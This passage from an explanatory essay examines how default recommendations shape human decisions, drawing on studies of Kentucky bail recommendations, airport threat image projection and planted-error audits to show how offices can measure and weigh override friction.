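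A second review does not change the live screen. The office draws a random sample of accepted cases and gives each to a colleague who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. If the colleague decided exactly as the first person would have under the same conditions, she would choose B in 35 of every 95 accepted files (37%) without the recommendation, but in 20 (21%) if she saw it on a neutral screen. The test therefore detects induced agreement only if the recommendation is hidden from the second reviewer.

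Colleagues also disagree for ordinary reasons, so the office needs some files that two people judge separately without a recommendation. Only disagreement beyond the level found between those two people points to a problem with the acceptances. At five minutes a file, 200 reviews take about 17 hours. Unlike appeals against Cigna denials, a random sample doesn't depend on who has the patience to complain, and the office can correct the mistakes it finds.

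### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

When an organisation can't randomise a default, it may be able to get a similar comparison from a cut-off in a score. Cases just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, but only those on one side get the default. If decisions change sharply at the cut-off, the default is a likely cause, provided nothing else changes there.

In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, describes the case, and gets a decision on bail within a few minutes. The judge may require money before the defendant can leave jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened after a June 2011 law recommended release without money bail for defendants whom a checklist rated low or moderate risk. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were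 enough.

The checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and a total of 14 or more counted as high risk. Judges heard the risk level but not the points. They were used to such ratings because Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to Minneapolis Fed material on the study. The 2011 law therefore added a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already hear.

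Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. For low- and moderate-risk cases, the share of decisions without money bail rose 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. For high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, the share barely changed. The Intercept (2020) also reports a 13-point increase in people released without having to post bail in the months after the assessments became mandatory.

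Adding the estimated increases to the earlier rates gives approximate override rates after the law:

| Cases with the recommendation | No money bail before | Increase | Approximate override rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | 54% |
| 13 points, just below the cut-off | 18% | 10 points | 72% |
| 0 points | 60% | 15 points | 25% |
| Minor charge and 0 points | 66% | 15 points | 19% |

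Judges overrode the recommendation in more than half of cases, yet it increased decisions without money bail by about half. A high override rate can therefore accompany a large effect, as it did at Yale, where surgeons overrode a 12-pill default three times in four. Judges overrode the recommendation least often for the defendants they had least reason to worry about.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) gives a higher figure, with the median judge overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. The figures may differ because one is a median across judges and the other is a rate across cases, and because Albright left out some minor offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. The brief also reports that the share of defendants released rose by only 4 points, when full compliance would have raised it by 37. This is consistent with the 15-point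 change in bail decisions, since some defendants pay their bail and leave jail anyway.

#### The jump at 14 points

Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off to isolate the effect of the recommendation. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But the judge also heard "moderate" for the group below and "high" for the group above, and more people in the high-risk group had earlier felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation.

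Part of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, since officers didn't have to mention it before the law. Albright estimated the size of this effect at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of the recommendation of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the cut-off where the recommendation changes, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for cases near that cut-off.

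That range is less certain than it looks because it covers different assumptions but not sampling error, and because the data include less than three months from before the law. A simpler check is to look at people with minor charges and no risk factors. A judge can see that they are low risk without an algorithm, but their chance of avoiding money bail also rose by about 15 points.

#### Less blame for following advice

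Saying "flight risk" takes too little effort to explain much of this. Albright attributes it to blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail when the expected loss from detaining a defendant is lower than the expected loss from releasing one who then misses court or is arrested again. If the law recommended release, the judge can point to the law, which reduces the expected loss from releasing the defendant. In terms of the earlier override model, this changes L without changing the judge's estimate of the danger.

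Albright shows convincingly that new information about risk can't be the main reason. Her evidence that blame is the reason is weaker, because Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the duty to give a reason at the same time and for the same cases. A judge may find it awkward to justify money bail for someone with a clean record, or may respect the legislature's view of how much risk is acceptable. Her paper's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". To separate these explanations, Kentucky would have had to exempt some judges from giving reasons.

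*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. This indirectly supports the blame explanation, since the work of overriding presumably didn't change with the election date. An office whose override rate falls should therefore check whether staff have become more worried about criticism before attributing the drop to the screen.

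### Fictional bombs in airport luggage

A planted-error test in live work mixes cases with known answers into people's real ones. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use threat image projection, software that inserts a prerecorded picture of a threat, such as a bomb, into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer flags the bag and shows her the result.

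*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes planted threats as the usual way for airports to measure detection rates. The results can inform decisions about working conditions, such as how long officers screen without a break. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, and many airports would like longer sessions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of planted threats in which the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload and then declined faster. A count of flagged bags couldn't have shown this decline, because nobody would know how many threats the officers had missed.

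Measuring one person's performance takes many test items. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time and using a large library of images that represent the real range of threats. It also advises allowing for difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is harder to spot than one lying flat. If an officer catches 80% of 25 planted threats, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. With 400 threats, it falls to about 4. If one in a hundred files is planted, a caseworker who handles 40 files a day would need about three months to see 25 planted ones.

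Signal detection theory also requires the airport to count each officer's false alarms on ordinary bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the inserted images look artificial. If officers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they would spot a real bomb. Planting threats also makes them less rare, which probably keeps officers more alert. That is good for security, but it means the test changes the performance it measures.

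For decision-support software, the equivalent is a deliberately wrong recommendation in a case where the office already knows the right answer. The office has to make sure that an accepted error never takes effect, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Some errors also occur naturally. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which found that officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and that judges' sentences moved up or down with the mistakes.

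A caught-error rate still doesn't separate friction from inattention. To do that, the office has to plant the same errors on two screens, one with the usual override steps and one without them. If staff catch 45% of the errors on the first screen and 60% on the second, up to 15 points of the missed errors are friction acceptances. The experiment with emissions figures used this logic and found that extra correction work had only a small effect.

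### When easier overrides make decisions worse

A finding that friction accounts for 20 percentage points of acceptance is not enough to decide whether to remove the friction. If the software is more accurate than its users, getting them to override it more often, or adding steps before they can accept, may slow the work and lead to worse decisions. When there are two options and mistakes are equally serious either way, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

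Suppose the invented office's recommendations are right in 90 of 100 files. On the original screen, staff override 5 recommendations and are right in 4 of those cases, so 93 files are correct. On the equal-effort screen, they override 25 but are right in only 8, so 81 files are correct. The friction was mostly filtering out weak objections. It could also filter out good ones, because the extra steps deter people who don't care much about the outcome, whether or not they are right. A second review of accepted cases would show which kind of objection the office is losing.

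Evidence from bail decisions favours the algorithm over most judges who override it. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, so they developed methods for outcomes that are only partly visible. In the published version, they report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random.

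The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and were less likely to overreact to striking events. For example, Albright mentions that judges in the same study became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. An average across all judges would hide the better performance of this 10%, and making every override harder would suppress their overrides along with everyone else's.

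Overrides also help when people know something the software doesn't. In Allegheny County, hotline staff overrode flags more often when the flags came from a fault, because staff had the caller's account and the family's records. A bail judge has a few minutes on the phone and hears much of the information the checklist uses, so she has less to add. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could see the whole image, but most still did badly when the suggestion was wrong, which suggests that access to the evidence isn't enough.

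More acceptance doesn't guarantee better results either. When judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain, the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

The delay is easier to estimate. Adding ten seconds to every acceptance in an office that handles 40,000 files a year would add about 111 hours of work, while running the tests on 5% of files would add about six. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on even the neutral cookie banner, and that going through the settings menu increased the time by more than half. They estimate that letting users choose once in the browser would benefit them far more than any improvement to the banners, because they would no longer be asked repeatedly.

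Among designs that ask on every site, the cookie study's best one shows all the options openly and accepts cookies if the user closes the banner. It keeps a default that suits most people and makes refusing easy. Similarly, the taxi study, *Defaults and Decisions*, estimates that adding a 15% button to the tip menu would give passengers 69% of the achievable benefit, at a cost of 5.4% of revenue. Many passengers would no longer need to override the menu.
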